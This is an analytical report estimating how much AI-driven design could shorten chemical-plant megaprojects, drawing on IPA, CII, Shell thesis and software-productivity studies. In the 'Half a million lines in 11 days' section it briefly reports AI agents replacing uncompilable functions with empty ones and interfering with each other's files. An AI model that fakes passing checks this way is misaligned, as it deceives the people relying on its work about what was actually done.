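Finished designs can also wait for funding. IPA's *Sustaining Capital Project Sanction / Authorization Duration* reports that most of the projects in an industry study took longer than planned to receive full funding. The study covered sustaining capital, which companies spend mainly to keep existing operations going. How long approval takes can depend heavily on who gives it. A megaproject usually needs approval from the board, so it may well wait longer than a project that a site manager can approve.

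Part of this delay comes from the design. IPA found that projects with very poor front-end loading spent longer in authorization, which it considers rational because executives should hesitate over a badly defined project. A team with instant designers could fill the gaps before the review. But greenfield projects, those on new sites, passed through authorization fastest, even though they often face stakeholder problems that expansions don't. Quick approval therefore doesn't reliably show that a project is ready.

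A long wait for funding can also create a labour shortage. Engineers may move to other projects before the money arrives, so the owner has to pay them to stay or assemble a new team later. Free design labour would remove this cost but wouldn't shorten the wait.

Preparing for a decision takes time too. At the Department of Energy, the National Research Council saw polished presentations, rehearsals and approvals by several layers of managers before a project reached the decision-maker. It argued that the decision has to be on the critical path but the preparation doesn't, because teams know in advance which documents each review requires. Department staff and contractors blamed the reviews for long delays, but the reviewers knew of no valid data to confirm or refute this.

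Faster design could shorten some decisions indirectly. The National Research Council criticized teams that presented only one proposal, because an executive who disliked it could only send it back for rework. If design took almost no time, the team could bring three worked-out proposals to the same meeting. The executives might then choose one on the spot, or take longer because they had more to compare.

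Mishra's staffing evidence and IPA's findings on authorization are compatible because they mostly concern different stages of the front end. Understaffing delays the documents that go to the gate, and authorization starts once they are ready. Neither source measures how much of the front end goes to preparing documents and how much to authorization, and IPA doesn't report how long authorization takes in weeks or months.

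### The labour-bound share

Estimating the labour-bound share requires a breakdown of the critical path. This table divides a hypothetical front end of 22 months (96 weeks), 10 for FEL 2 and 12 for FEL 3, into the four kinds of time. It counts each week once, under whatever was holding up the project at the time.

| Kind of time | FEL 2 (weeks) | FEL 3 (weeks) | Both (weeks) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
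| Design work | 12 | 25 | 37 | 39% |
| Decisions | 14 | 12 | 26 | 27% |
| Physical facts | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Outside answers | 8 | 15 | 23 | 24% |
| Total | 44 | 52 | 96 | 100% |

In FEL 2, the engineers spend 12 weeks comparing options, drawing the PFDs and estimating the cost. The project waits 10 weeks for soil and gas tests and eight for licensors' proposals, and negotiations and the gate review take 14. In FEL 3, the engineers spend 25 weeks on the P&IDs, the layout and the estimate. They wait 15 weeks for vendors' data and quotes, and 12 for the owner's comments and full funding.

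Design work is then 27% of FEL 2 and 48% of FEL 3, which contains far more of the engineering.

The 39% for the whole front end could easily be too high. When design takes no time, a test or negotiation that used to run alongside it can start to hold up the project, as the laboratory did in the sulphur example. If this cancels a third of the saving, instant design would save about 25 weeks, or 26%. The 39% could also be too low for a team short of engineers. If design work took 50% longer, it would fill 55.5 weeks of a 114.5-week front end, or 48%.

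The labour-bound share of the front end is therefore plausibly 25–50%, with a best guess of about 40% for a project that has its basic data on time. If the partners have not agreed on a gas price, the share is probably near 25% or lower. Under the broad reading, the saving in this example could reach 63% if all the outside answers were office work, but permits with a fixed comment period would reduce it.

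In early detailed engineering, the labour-bound share is probably higher, at 40–60%. At the ammonia plant, design work by the contractor takes three of the five months between FID and the compressor order, or 60%. If one of those three months is spent waiting for the owner's comments, the share falls to 40%. These percentages apply only to the period before the first major orders and construction drawings.

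Both ranges are judgements about invented schedules. George's 37% of activity-days and the 13% derived from Mishra's account are consistent with the range for the front end, but neither measures labour-bound time. The ranges also assume that the instant designs are correct and need no extra weeks of checking. An owner could make a better estimate by using the records of one finished project to note, for each week on the critical path, whether the designers were working or waiting.

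## Checking how far AI has shortened engineering work so far

In tests and pilots, AI has cut some plant-engineering tasks from weeks to a day, or from hours to minutes. A search found no completed megaproject with a published figure for the months saved, so it is unknown whether AI has shortened any. The best evidence is for process simulation. Most figures for drawings and safety documents come from organisations that sell, use or promote the tools.

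Completed projects are unlikely to provide much evidence yet. A project that used AI from the start of FEL 2 in January 2025 and took Merrow's average of 66 months would start up in July 2030. If its front end took 22 months, it would reach the final investment decision (FID) in November 2026. Evidence of shorter front ends could therefore appear years before evidence of earlier startups.

### A timed test of process simulation

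A process simulation is a computer model that calculates the flow, temperature, pressure and composition of every stream in a plant. Engineers use it, mostly in FEL 2, to get the numbers for the process flow diagrams (PFDs). They choose the equipment, connect it and adjust the operating conditions until the calculation converges, meaning that the model's equations balance throughout the plant.

*From Text to Simulation* (Tian, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this from a written description. It has four agents, programs that use a large language model to work through a task in steps. The first works out what the user wants, the second chooses and connects the equipment, the third sets the temperatures and pressures, and the fourth scores the result. The system starts with three designs and revises them repeatedly. It also returns to some failed designs that scored well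 on a criterion such as cost or safety.

The researchers tested the system on 1,000 process descriptions and timed three chemical engineering PhD students doing the same kind of work by hand.

| Method | Average time | Simulations that converged |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 2 hours 18 minutes | 100% |
| Four-agent system | 15 minutes | 80% |
| MetaGPT, a general-purpose agent system | 10 minutes | 49% |
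| GPT-4o, answering directly | 1.4 minutes | 23% |

The four-agent system took 89% less time than the students, but that figure doesn't account for the fifth of its simulations that failed. If an engineer redid those by hand in the students' average time, the average for all the tasks would be 42 minutes, a saving of 69%. The failed tasks were probably harder than average. If they took twice as long by hand, the saving would be 50%.

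A design can also converge and still be bad. In one example, GPT-4o designed a flash drum, which separates vapour from liquid, with only one outlet. Another system's design for separating benzene from toluene met the basic requirements but didn't recycle product that missed the specification. Tian and colleagues scored quality with their own agent and ran the designs in their own simulator, so nobody outside the team has confirmed the scores.

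All four agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer model would probably fail less often. More searching with the same model helped very little. Trying five alternatives at each step instead of two raised the average time from 12 to 20 minutes and the convergence rate from 79.8% to 80.6%.

Other researchers have connected agents to other simulators. *Context is all you need* (2026) describes one agent that works out a sequence of separation steps and a second that writes it up for the Chemasim simulator. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) describes an agent that analyses a plant for separating water and methanol. The paper evaluates the agent's answers qualitatively and does not compare its speed with an engineer's.

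Even a large cut in simulation time shortens a project only slightly. Suppose simulation takes three of the 12 weeks of design work in the ammonia plant's FEL 2, and AI cuts that time by 69%. The 96-week front end would then be about two weeks shorter, or about 2%, provided nothing else delays it.

### Reading and checking drawings

Software can check a piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) only if it has a record of what connects to what, but many P&IDs exist only as images. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) investigates whether language models that accept images can turn them into a graph, with a node for each piece of equipment or instrument and a link for each pipe or signal. Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)*, start from drawings already in a structured format, so an engineer can ask questions about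 them in plain language.

Structured drawings are much safer to check than images. Suppose a P&ID has 200 connections and a model reads each one correctly 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it reads only about 13% of such drawings without a mistake. A structured drawing already has the connections in its data, so software can check a rule such as "every pump has a check valve downstream" with a simple search.

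Two large engineering contractors are trying out checks of this kind. Octave (2026), which sells engineering software, reports that agents check structured P&IDs for MAIRE, an Italian contractor, after every revision. It also reports that agents turn the design standards of Fluor, an American contractor, into checks on the 3D model, such as whether a worker has enough room to reach a valve. Octave gives no time saving for Fluor. It says customers are now asking how to move such tools into production.

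Two other figures come from outside plant-wide design. *IndustrialMind.ai Announces AI Deployment at ANDRITZ to Augment Engineering Capabilities* (2026), a press release from a software seller, describes "early observations" of drawing reviews at a manufacturer of hydraulic equipment parts. The Asia Business Daily reported in December 2024 that the contractor Hyundai Engineering had automated the design of pipe racks and steel shelters.

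| Task | Reported saving | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Checking P&IDs at MAIRE | From hours to minutes | Software seller |
| Planning workshop fabrication at MAIRE | Up to 60% of manual effort | Software seller |
| Reviewing part drawings at ANDRITZ | Up to 30% of review time | Software seller |
| Designing pipe racks and shelters at Hyundai Engineering | More than 30% of hours | Contractor |

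None of these figures has an error rate, and "up to" gives the best result rather than the average. A check that takes minutes but misses one fault in ten could add more time on site than it saves in the office. The gains on P&ID checks are still plausible, because computers have long been good at applying fixed rules to structured data.

None of these results covers pipe routing, purchase specifications or bid comparison. Pipe routing matters especially because piping design had the greatest effect on completion dates in Yi and colleagues' simulations.

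In an article by Autodesk, which sells design software, a MAIRE manager also says that MAIRE's new way of working "shortens schedule durations", but the article gives no number of days or months. According to the article, more than 200 MAIRE engineers are still moving over 100 AI tools towards deployment.

Evidence from owners is scarcer. In BIC Magazine's *Brian Ferrier on Chevron’s global engineering strategy*, Ferrier says that Chevron uses AI in early engineering and that AI will be most useful with standard designs, but he gives no figures.

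Engineers at one consultancy that works on large capital projects were much less impressed with AI, according to a survey described in SA Instrumentation & Control's *Engineers, AI and the risk of cognitive surrender* (2026). Many had tried AI and often failed to get useful results, and some believed that correcting its output took longer than doing the job properly from the start. This was one short survey before a workshop, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but the satisfied customers in sellers' press releases are no more representative.

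### Safety reviews and licensing documents

During front-end engineering, a team usually carries out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). It goes through the P&IDs section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a pump stopped or a pressure rose too high. AI could list such deviations before the team meets, but there is little evidence on how well it does this.

*SAFARI* (2026) tests several leading language models on real industrial hazard analyses, using a rating scheme from the car industry. It describes earlier work on AI in safety engineering as mostly case studies and individual systems, with no large benchmark for this kind of analysis. A chemical plant has different hazards from a car, so even a good score on this test would not show that AI can run a HAZOP.

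In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy reported that an AI tool from the company Everstar had produced a 208-page nuclear licensing document in one day (*Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines*, 2026). The department says a team typically needs four to six weeks to do this.

The tool converted an existing safety analysis from the department's format into the sections that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects in a licence application. It also listed missing information. An expert reviewed the result and judged it favourably. The tool didn't design a reactor or analyse its safety from scratch.

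The department didn't time a team doing the same conversion, and its announcement doesn't give the number of errors the expert found. The partners were still developing a way to score the tool's output. The department, Everstar and Microsoft (which provides the computing platform) all had reasons to publicise a success.

Cutting the writing from six weeks to a day saves a lot of labour, but only a small part of the time it takes to get a licence. If six weeks of writing is followed by a two-year regulatory review, near-instant writing shortens the total by about 5%. The department also cites a study estimating that AI could cut both writing and regulatory review by as much as 50%, but that figure is for potential savings.

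### A target of twice the speed

The Genesis Mission is the US government's programme for speeding up research with AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets an official target of "at least 2x schedule acceleration" in deploying nuclear power, and also calls for operating costs more than 50% lower. The department published the list of challenges in February 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

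This is a goal, not a forecast or a result. The department doesn't state which schedule it wants to halve, and the target covers licensing, manufacture, construction and operation as well as design. Faster design alone could not halve the schedule of a typical megaproject. Execution takes 44 months of Merrow's 66-month cycle, so even eliminating the front end would not cut the total to 33 months. Execution of the Finnish reactor Olkiluoto 3 took more than 15 years.

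The main project working towards the target is Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) announced that the project will receive $60 million over three years if Congress provides the money. The first production version of the software is due by March 2027.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* may eventually produce better evidence than the contractors' pilots, because it promises to document a baseline before anyone uses an AI workflow and to publish the data and test methods so that others can repeat the comparison. But its three years of funding, starting in July 2026, would end in mid-2029, probably too early to have timed a commercial reactor from first design to startup.

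### More code than software

The best measurements of how much of the gain from speeding up one task carries through to the finished product come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

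This table shows the output of developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
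| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At that value, AI's output is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it.

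A simplified version of their model shows why this matters. Let A be the amount of code and H the amount of human review, both equal to 1 before AI. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

Output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even an infinite amount of code raises it only to 1.26. If the developers also double the amount of review, output reaches 2.27. (The equal weights are invented, and the researchers' own model has several stages instead of one.)

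The same reasoning applies to a plant where engineers wait for the owner's comments on their drawings. Once drawing is fast, speeding it up further saves almost no time, but getting comments sooner saves a lot.

These figures don't transfer directly to engineering design. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software. They also counted releases, not the time each one took. If developers worked on one release at a time, 30% more releases would mean 23% less time per release, but most work on several things at once. More releases also didn't lead to more use. In four large app marketplaces, people didn't download or rate new apps any more in total than before.

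The study is observational, so its matching may miss differences between developers who adopt AI and those who don't. Trials that assign AI at random avoid this problem, but they are becoming harder to run. An earlier trial, which Demirer and colleagues cite, found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. When METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a newer experiment, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR considers the new results unreliable but thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year before.

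Engineering contractors could soon have the same problem. If every team uses AI, nobody will know how long a P&ID would have taken without it, so a contractor that wants to measure the saving should record its current times first.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

One large software project went much faster than those averages suggest. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year, but the agents finished in 11 days, with up to 64 working at once.

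Sumner, who created Bun, first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the AI model and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new code and two others checked it for faults. None of the code worked at first. The compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, found about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them.

At first, some agents interfered with each other's files, and others dealt with functions that wouldn't compile by replacing them with empty ones. Sumner noticed and changed the agents' instructions.

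The agents could recover from all this because Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on the old code. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The old program also defined exactly what the new one had to do, so nobody had to negotiate the requirements.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the AI model, and the year of human work is his own estimate. But the new version is in use in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Sumner says the tool has included it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs of it in his own copy. Since 17 June was 44 days after the agents started, the time to reach users fell from at least a year to about six weeks. That is a factor of eight, compared with 33 for the writing and testing.

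The closest match to the Bun work in plant design would be redrawing an existing plant to a new standard. The old plant's drawings and operating records would define a correct result, much as the old code did. A new ammonia plant on an unfamiliar site has no such reference.

### What software can check in a plant

Many parts of a plant's design do have automatic checks, but the checks depend on assumptions that only measurement or construction can confirm. These are some examples from the ammonia plant:

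| Part of the design | What software can check | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | Whether what enters each vessel also leaves it | How much sulphur the natural gas contains |
| P&IDs | Whether valves and instruments follow the rules | Whether operators can handle an upset |
| 3D model | Whether pipes collide or block access | Whether the compressor's nozzles match its drawing |
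| Foundations | Whether they carry the load on the assumed soil | What the soil is like between the boreholes |
| Reactor | What the model predicts for fresh catalyst | How fast the catalyst wears out |

For the checks in the first column, AI agents can work as they did on Bun, proposing a design, running the calculation, correcting the errors and trying again thousands of times at almost no cost. Each attempt at a check in the second column needs a laboratory, a pilot plant or a construction site. If the soil under the compressor is softer than the engineers assumed, the builder may find out only after pouring the foundation.

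Prometheus depends on physical tests too. Idaho National Laboratory lists two supercomputers among the project's key facilities, along with a test reactor, a reactor for studying sudden changes in power, and a loop for testing mechanical equipment.

### Sign-off and liability

In the United States and Canada, a licensed engineer also generally has to sign and seal designs that affect public safety, although many US states exempt companies that design their own industrial facilities. The engineer takes responsibility for the design by signing it, and can lose their licence or be sued if the work is negligent. It would therefore be reckless to sign drawings that nobody had reviewed, however good the software was.

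Owners want a contractor that will pay for its mistakes, even where no law requires an engineer's seal. Morningstar's *AI Impact on Engineering and Construction Firms* argues that regulation and legal liability will keep human engineers essential in fields such as nuclear power, regardless of what AI can do. In EC&M's *Inside the Electrical Industry’s AI Learning Curve*, Elbert, an executive at the engineering contractor Black & Veatch, also calls a human in the loop "really essential" in design and construction.

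Review therefore limits how much time AI can save. Suppose two of the eight weeks that engineers spend on a section's P&IDs go to checking. If AI does all the drawing but people check as carefully as before, the work takes two weeks instead of eight. If checking takes twice as long because the reviewers didn't make the design decisions themselves, the work takes four weeks, and the saving falls from 75% to 50%.

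More reviewers could share the checking, but Mishra reports that many companies are already short of experienced engineers. Reviewers may also check less carefully when the output looks polished, which psychologists call automation bias. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, draws on research into this bias from medicine and national security.

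Contracts can also slow adoption. Morningstar notes that engineering firms paid by the hour could lose revenue when AI makes them more efficient, unless they move to fixed prices or payment by results. An owner who wants faster design may have to pay for finished drawings instead of hours.

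## Judging what better design saves during construction

If design labour were nearly free, an owner could finish the design sooner or spend the same months making it more complete. Thoroughly defined projects cost less and finish closer to their promised dates, but whether they take fewer months to build is much less clear. More complete design alone would probably shorten a megaproject's 44 months of execution by about one month, and possibly not at all.

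### How a design mistake reaches the site

Suppose the engineers on the invented ammonia plant overlook an operating condition and specify a cooler that is too small. If a checker notices the mistake during front-end engineering design (FEED), the engineers can fix it in a few days by rerunning a calculation and drawing a larger box on the plot plan.

If nobody notices the error until 14 months after the final investment decision (FID), a crew has already poured the foundation and the manufacturer is building the small cooler. The designers need three weeks to correct the drawings, the manufacturer needs 26 weeks to build a larger cooler, and the crew needs two weeks to install it. The new cooler is in place after 31 weeks. If the rest of the plant needs it within 20 weeks, startup is 11 weeks late.

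If the design work were instant, that delay would fall from 11 weeks to eight. Finding the mistake during FEED would have avoided the delay entirely. Better design can therefore save more construction time than faster design on a project that would otherwise have such mistakes.

Smaller mistakes waste the crews' time too. Buyers order valves from lists that designers compile from the drawings, so if a designer adds a branch line after the order, the crew has no valve for it. A workshop may weld pipe from a drawing that the designers later revise, and then have to cut it apart. If each worker on a 2,000-person site loses half an hour a day, the site loses 1,000 hours of work daily.

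In the same newsletter as Mishra, Barshop describes a similar sequence on real projects. As the design progressed, the teams found they had underestimated the scope. The extra engineering and procurement delayed construction and made the crews less productive.

If design labour were free, engineers could check more operating conditions, recheck every drawing after each change, and complete more than the usual quarter of the engineering before the final investment decision. How much this would help depends on how many of a badly defined project's problems come from its drawings.

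### What the FEL Index rates

IPA's front-end loading (FEL) Index combines more than 100 measures of project definition in three groups. Van der Weijde lists the main items, which this table sorts by who has to supply them.

| Group | Mainly from designers | Mainly from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Site factors | Equipment layout | Soil data, environmental and safety requirements, local labour, materials, infrastructure |
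| Engineering definition | Detailed scope, flow diagrams, heat and material balances, P&IDs, electrical diagrams, equipment specifications, cost estimate | Properties of raw materials and products, agreement of operations, maintenance and business staff |
| Execution plan | | Contracts, regulation, staffing, schedule, startup plans, cost control, material management |

By this count, designers supply eight of about 34 items, roughly a quarter. This sorting is a matter of judgement, and IPA may give the P&IDs much more weight than the overtime plan. AI could also draft a schedule or a staffing plan, but the owner would still have to find the staff. Merrow says the work the index measures is the owner's job, not the contractors'.

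Munshi, writing in the same newsletter as Marton, says that execution planning is the weakest of the three groups on large projects and strongly affects the schedule. Only 45% of the projects in his sample had an owner's construction manager at authorization, a gap that more drawings wouldn't fill.

IPA calls its "Best Practical" rating the optimal level of definition for starting execution. If design became free, the optimum might be closer to complete drawings. IPA's results come from owners who had to pay for every extra drawing, so they are a poor guide to how much the extra drawings would help.

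### Success rates and savings in IPA's data

Merrow found that 83% of the best-prepared megaprojects succeeded, compared with 34% overall. The owners of the best-prepared projects had completed the basic data, the shaping and the project definition. On average, these projects finished 4% behind schedule, cost 2% less than authorized after adjusting for inflation, and cost 7% less than the industry average. None had severe and continuing production problems.

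Good definition was more common than success. At authorization, 48% of the megaprojects had a Best or Good rating, which is about 247 of the 514. Even if all 174 successes came from that group, only about 70% of it succeeded, and the true figure is lower if any poorly defined project succeeded. A good rating alone therefore can't explain a success rate of 83%. (The calculation would not rule this out if Merrow counted definition as complete only with a Best rating, which 20% of the projects had.)

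Marton links better definition to a 15% cost saving, based on a study of more than 4,500 projects at existing plants. For a company that spends $200 million on such projects, that would be $30 million. Marton compared Good and Best projects with Poor ones, so a company whose projects were already Fair should expect a smaller saving.

Marton also reports that only projects with Good or Best definition had a positive rate of return, and that the return fell by two percentage points with each lower rating. This is weaker evidence, because a project's return also depends on prices and demand. A business with a profitable product can more easily afford thorough definition, so the profit may partly explain the rating.

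### Less slip or less time

A smaller schedule slip doesn't necessarily mean a shorter project. Suppose two owners each take 44 months to build the same plant. One promised 37 months and slipped by 19%. The other understood the work better, promised 42 months and slipped by 5%. The second owner's lenders and customers are happier, but the plant took just as long to build.

Better definition can reduce slip by preventing delays or by making the promised schedule more realistic, but only preventing delays brings startup forward. Merrow's 4% could reflect either effect, because his criteria for success measure time only by slip, although they include cost compared with similar projects.

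IPA's comparison of low-carbon projects gives both planned durations and slip. The 12 projects in Barshop's study were in areas such as biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture. Their owners had hurried them to secure subsidies, and they started with Poor definition.

The 436 comparison projects were of similar technical complexity. The durations below use his example of a project that normally takes 30 months.

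| | 12 low-carbon projects | 436 comparison projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average definition at FID | Poor | Fair |
| Planned execution | 26 months | 30 months |
| Average slip | 46% | 25% |
| Actual execution | 38 months | 37.5 months |
| Average cost growth | 31% | 0% |

Barshop says the low-carbon projects took seven to eight months longer than the industry average. That is true if the average project takes 30 months. But if the comparison projects planned for 30 months and slipped by 25%, they took 37.5 months, almost exactly as long as the low-carbon ones. In that case, the low-carbon projects slipped by 46% rather than 25% almost entirely because they had planned to finish sooner.

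The difference in cost is much harder to attribute to other causes. Barshop removed the effect of price increases after the pandemic, and all 12 projects used commercially proven technology. Half used technology new to the company, but their histories showed that technical problems had not caused the overruns.

Poor definition may still have slowed the work, and the owners may have made up the time by paying for overtime and extra crews. That would explain why the projects took about as long as others but cost so much more. The two effects cannot be separated because there were only 12 projects, and hurried plans and poor definition occurred together.

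The story does suggest that faster design could help an owner with a subsidy deadline complete more of the design before the same FID date. The owner might then discover the missing scope while it was still cheap to add, and could learn that 26 months was unrealistic before promising it to the government.

### The 33 projects in CII's study

*Front End Engineering Design (FEED) for Large Industrial Projects* (Yussef, Gibson and colleagues, 2018), a study funded by the Construction Industry Institute (CII), found a similar difference in cost on 33 completed industrial projects worth $8.83 billion. It compared the projects by FEED maturity, meaning how fully the engineering documents were worked out. Projects with high maturity did better than those with low maturity "by 20 percent in terms of cost growth", measured against the budget at the end of FEED.

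The 20% almost certainly means percentage points. *The Cost Impact of Front End Engineering Design (FEED) Accuracy* (El Asmar and Gibson, 2018) reports that costs on the same projects grew by 9.5% on average, ranging from −27% to +53%. A fifth of 9.5% is only about two points, which would be hard to detect in so wide a range. If half the projects had high maturity, a 20-point difference would mean those projects finished about on budget and the others almost 20% over.

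Most of the projects were far smaller than a megaproject. The average cost was $276 million, half cost less than about $114 million, and the largest cost $1.9 billion. (El Asmar and Gibson also mention a $14 billion project, which can't be right if all 33 together cost $8.83 billion.)

El Asmar and Gibson also scored the projects on FEED "accuracy", by which they mean the conditions engineers worked under, not whether their drawings were correct. The 27 factors in the score include the leaders' experience, trust within the team and staff turnover. Free design labour could improve a few of the factors, such as the time and money allowed for FEED, or make them unnecessary.

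The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores, which ran from 24 to 97:

Cost growth (%) = 47 − 0.54 × accuracy score

A project with a score of 50 is predicted to overrun its budget by about 20%, and one with a score of 85 by about 1%. But the score explains only 18% of the variation in cost growth, and the predictions typically miss by 17 percentage points, so the project with a score of 85 could easily finish 15% under budget or 18% over.

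The effects of maturity and accuracy also seem to overlap. CII's *Assessing the Maturity and Accuracy of Front End Engineering Design* (2018) reports that projects high on both did 24% better on cost than projects low on both. The fitted line implies that the more accurate half of the projects should be about 13 points ahead of the less accurate half. If that advantage were separate from the 20 points for maturity, the combined difference should be about 33 points, not 24. Good teams probably produce more complete drawings, so part of the 20 points may be due to the team.

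CII's *The maturity and accuracy of front end engineering* says excellent results come when teams both work in the right environment and finish the engineering properly. CII admits the sample is relatively small but still calls the result conclusive, which is too strong for 33 projects. The researchers also scored projects that had already finished, so people who remembered a bad ending may have marked the early work down.

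The study offers little evidence that better design shortens the schedule. *A novel approach for measuring the accuracy of front end engineering design* lists schedule change among the outcomes examined, but CII's key findings mention only the 24% advantage in cost and a 12% advantage in "change performance", which concerns alterations during the project. The mechanism predicts fewer alterations, which should save some time, but CII would probably have mentioned a large gain in time.

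CII's larger figures for time come from older work. *Assessment of Effective Front End Planning Processes* (2013) reports cost differences of 6–25% and schedule differences of 6–39% for projects with effective front-end planning. CII's teams had studied 1,081 projects worth $96.5 billion since 1991, an average of about $89 million each.

Over 44 months of execution, 6% is less than three months and 39% is 17 months. The 39% is the most favourable result from two decades of assessments, not a typical one. If the percentages refer to slip, part of the difference could again come from more realistic promises. CII also develops the planning tools it recommends to members, although, unlike IPA, it doesn't depend on selling project evaluations.

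### Shell's projects

In a thesis, Van der Weijde tested the link within a single company, Shell, by calculating rank correlations from IPA's reports on up to 44 completed projects. Rank correlations show whether projects that rank higher on one measure tend to rank higher on another.

Better-defined projects kept closer to their cost estimates and did better on an overall score for cost, schedule and safety, but they didn't keep significantly closer to their schedules. They spent longer in the front end, but definition wasn't significantly linked to the total time from the start of project definition to steady operation. Van der Weijde concluded that faster execution made up for the extra months in the front end.

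That conclusion goes further than the data support. The sample is so small that a real loss or gain of a few months could easily go undetected. Shell's projects were also too alike to be a good test, because over 65% had ratings in the range that IPA considers best practical, and fewer than 10% were Fair or worse. The thesis therefore provides little evidence of how much a badly defined project would gain.

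If van der Weijde is right, though, instant design work would bring startup forward. Suppose that better definition takes three extra months before FID and saves three months afterwards. Today the owner would get a more predictable cost but no earlier startup. If design labour accounts for 40% of the extra time, instant design work would cut it to 1.8 months, and the plant would open 1.2 months sooner.

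The thesis also gives some support to the mechanism. Major late design changes occurred on 64% of the projects, and the projects without them did better on cost, schedule and overall. IPA's reports on individual projects attributed the changes to weak teams, poor cost and schedule control, incomplete scope, and failure to use certain design reviews at the right time. Van der Weijde reports that, of these causes, the statistics confirmed weak teams.

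Van der Weijde found that late changes usually increased the plant's value to the business, even though they hurt the project's results. For example, a company may be right to change the design after the final investment decision if it sees a better market for another product. Complete drawings wouldn't prevent that change, but faster designers could finish the redesign sooner.

Some of the thesis's other results show why a single correlation is weak evidence. Projects that Shell's own reviews rated more favorably before FID kept less closely to their schedules. Van der Weijde suggests that the teams became complacent or that reviewers came under pressure to let projects through. The result could also be due to chance, since the thesis tested many combinations and accepted results at the 10% significance level.

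### Does good definition cause good projects?

Nobody has randomly assigned projects to good or bad definition, so all these comparisons could reflect other differences between the projects. The most serious possibility is that competent owners both define and build their projects well.

IPA's own work supports this explanation. Marton found that at the sites with the best definition, specialists such as estimators, schedulers and construction managers changed at most half as often as at other sites. Those sites also trained their staff better and gave project managers fewer jobs at once. Stable, well-trained teams should run construction better even if their drawings are no more complete than other teams'.

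Merrow, in *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects*, also treats organization as central. Only 22% of the oil and gas megaprojects succeeded, compared with about 50% in other process industries. The other 78% overran their budgets by 33% and their schedules by 30% on average. He blames poor cooperation between departments within companies, which makes their projects more sensitive to poor preparation and aggressive schedules. Better preparation might therefore help poorly organized owners most, although they are also the least able to use a better design.

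IPA could reply that definition is part of what capable owners do. A stable team is useful partly because it finds the missing cooler before FID. That is reasonable, but it means the benefit comes from the team and its drawings together, so an owner who bought only the drawings would get less.

Easy projects could produce the same pattern, since a simple plant on a familiar site is easier both to define and to build. Merrow replies that his 174 successes were no easier than the failures. They faced hostile physical and social environments, were highly complex and were no different in size from the failures. This is a good answer for those kinds of difficulty, but it doesn't cover ones that are harder to measure, such as whether a government partner keeps its word.

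IPA's commercial interest in front-end loading is another reason for doubt. The CII study and the Shell thesis agree with IPA on cost, but neither is fully independent, because CII has its own tools to promote and the thesis uses IPA's ratings. However, IPA audits projects before FID, when nobody knows how they will turn out, so its ratings are less vulnerable to hindsight than the scores in CII's study.

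Definition also can't explain all of the recent decline. Munshi says the average rating of large projects has stayed around Fair for more than a decade, while slip has roughly doubled over two decades. Unless most of that doubling came before the ratings levelled off, something else, such as slower suppliers or inexperienced contractors, must be delaying projects.

The cost advantage is therefore probably real but smaller than the published differences. The evidence on time is mixed, even before accounting for the effect of better owners. The Shell projects showed no significant gain in time, and the low-carbon projects took about as long as better-defined ones.

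### How much extra design labour could deliver

If a megaproject has a promised execution time of 37 months and slips by 18%, as Munshi reports for large projects, it takes about 44 months. If it slips by 4%, like Merrow's best-prepared megaprojects, it takes about 38.5 months. Complete preparation could therefore save just over five months, but this estimate is generous because it assumes that the promised time stays the same.

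Extra design would account for only part of those five months. If half of the difference comes from better owners and more realistic promises, about 2.6 months remain. Those months depend on basic data, stakeholder agreement and project definition together, and designers do only part of the project definition. If extra design accounts for two fifths of the remainder, it saves about one month, or a fifth of the original difference.

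Both fractions are judgements. The saving could be zero if incomplete data or a missing construction manager caused the delays. It could reach about three months on a project that would otherwise start with poor drawings because of a deadline or a shortage of engineers. Some of that saving would overlap with the time gained by issuing late drawings sooner, so adding the two would count some time twice.

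The same fifth of Marton's 15% cost advantage would be a 3% saving, or $150 million on a $5 billion plant. Megaprojects may gain less, because more of them already have good definition. Even so, the cost saving is easier to believe than the time saving, because IPA and CII both found it and the Shell projects showed a similar pattern.

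## Calculating the months that free design labour would remove

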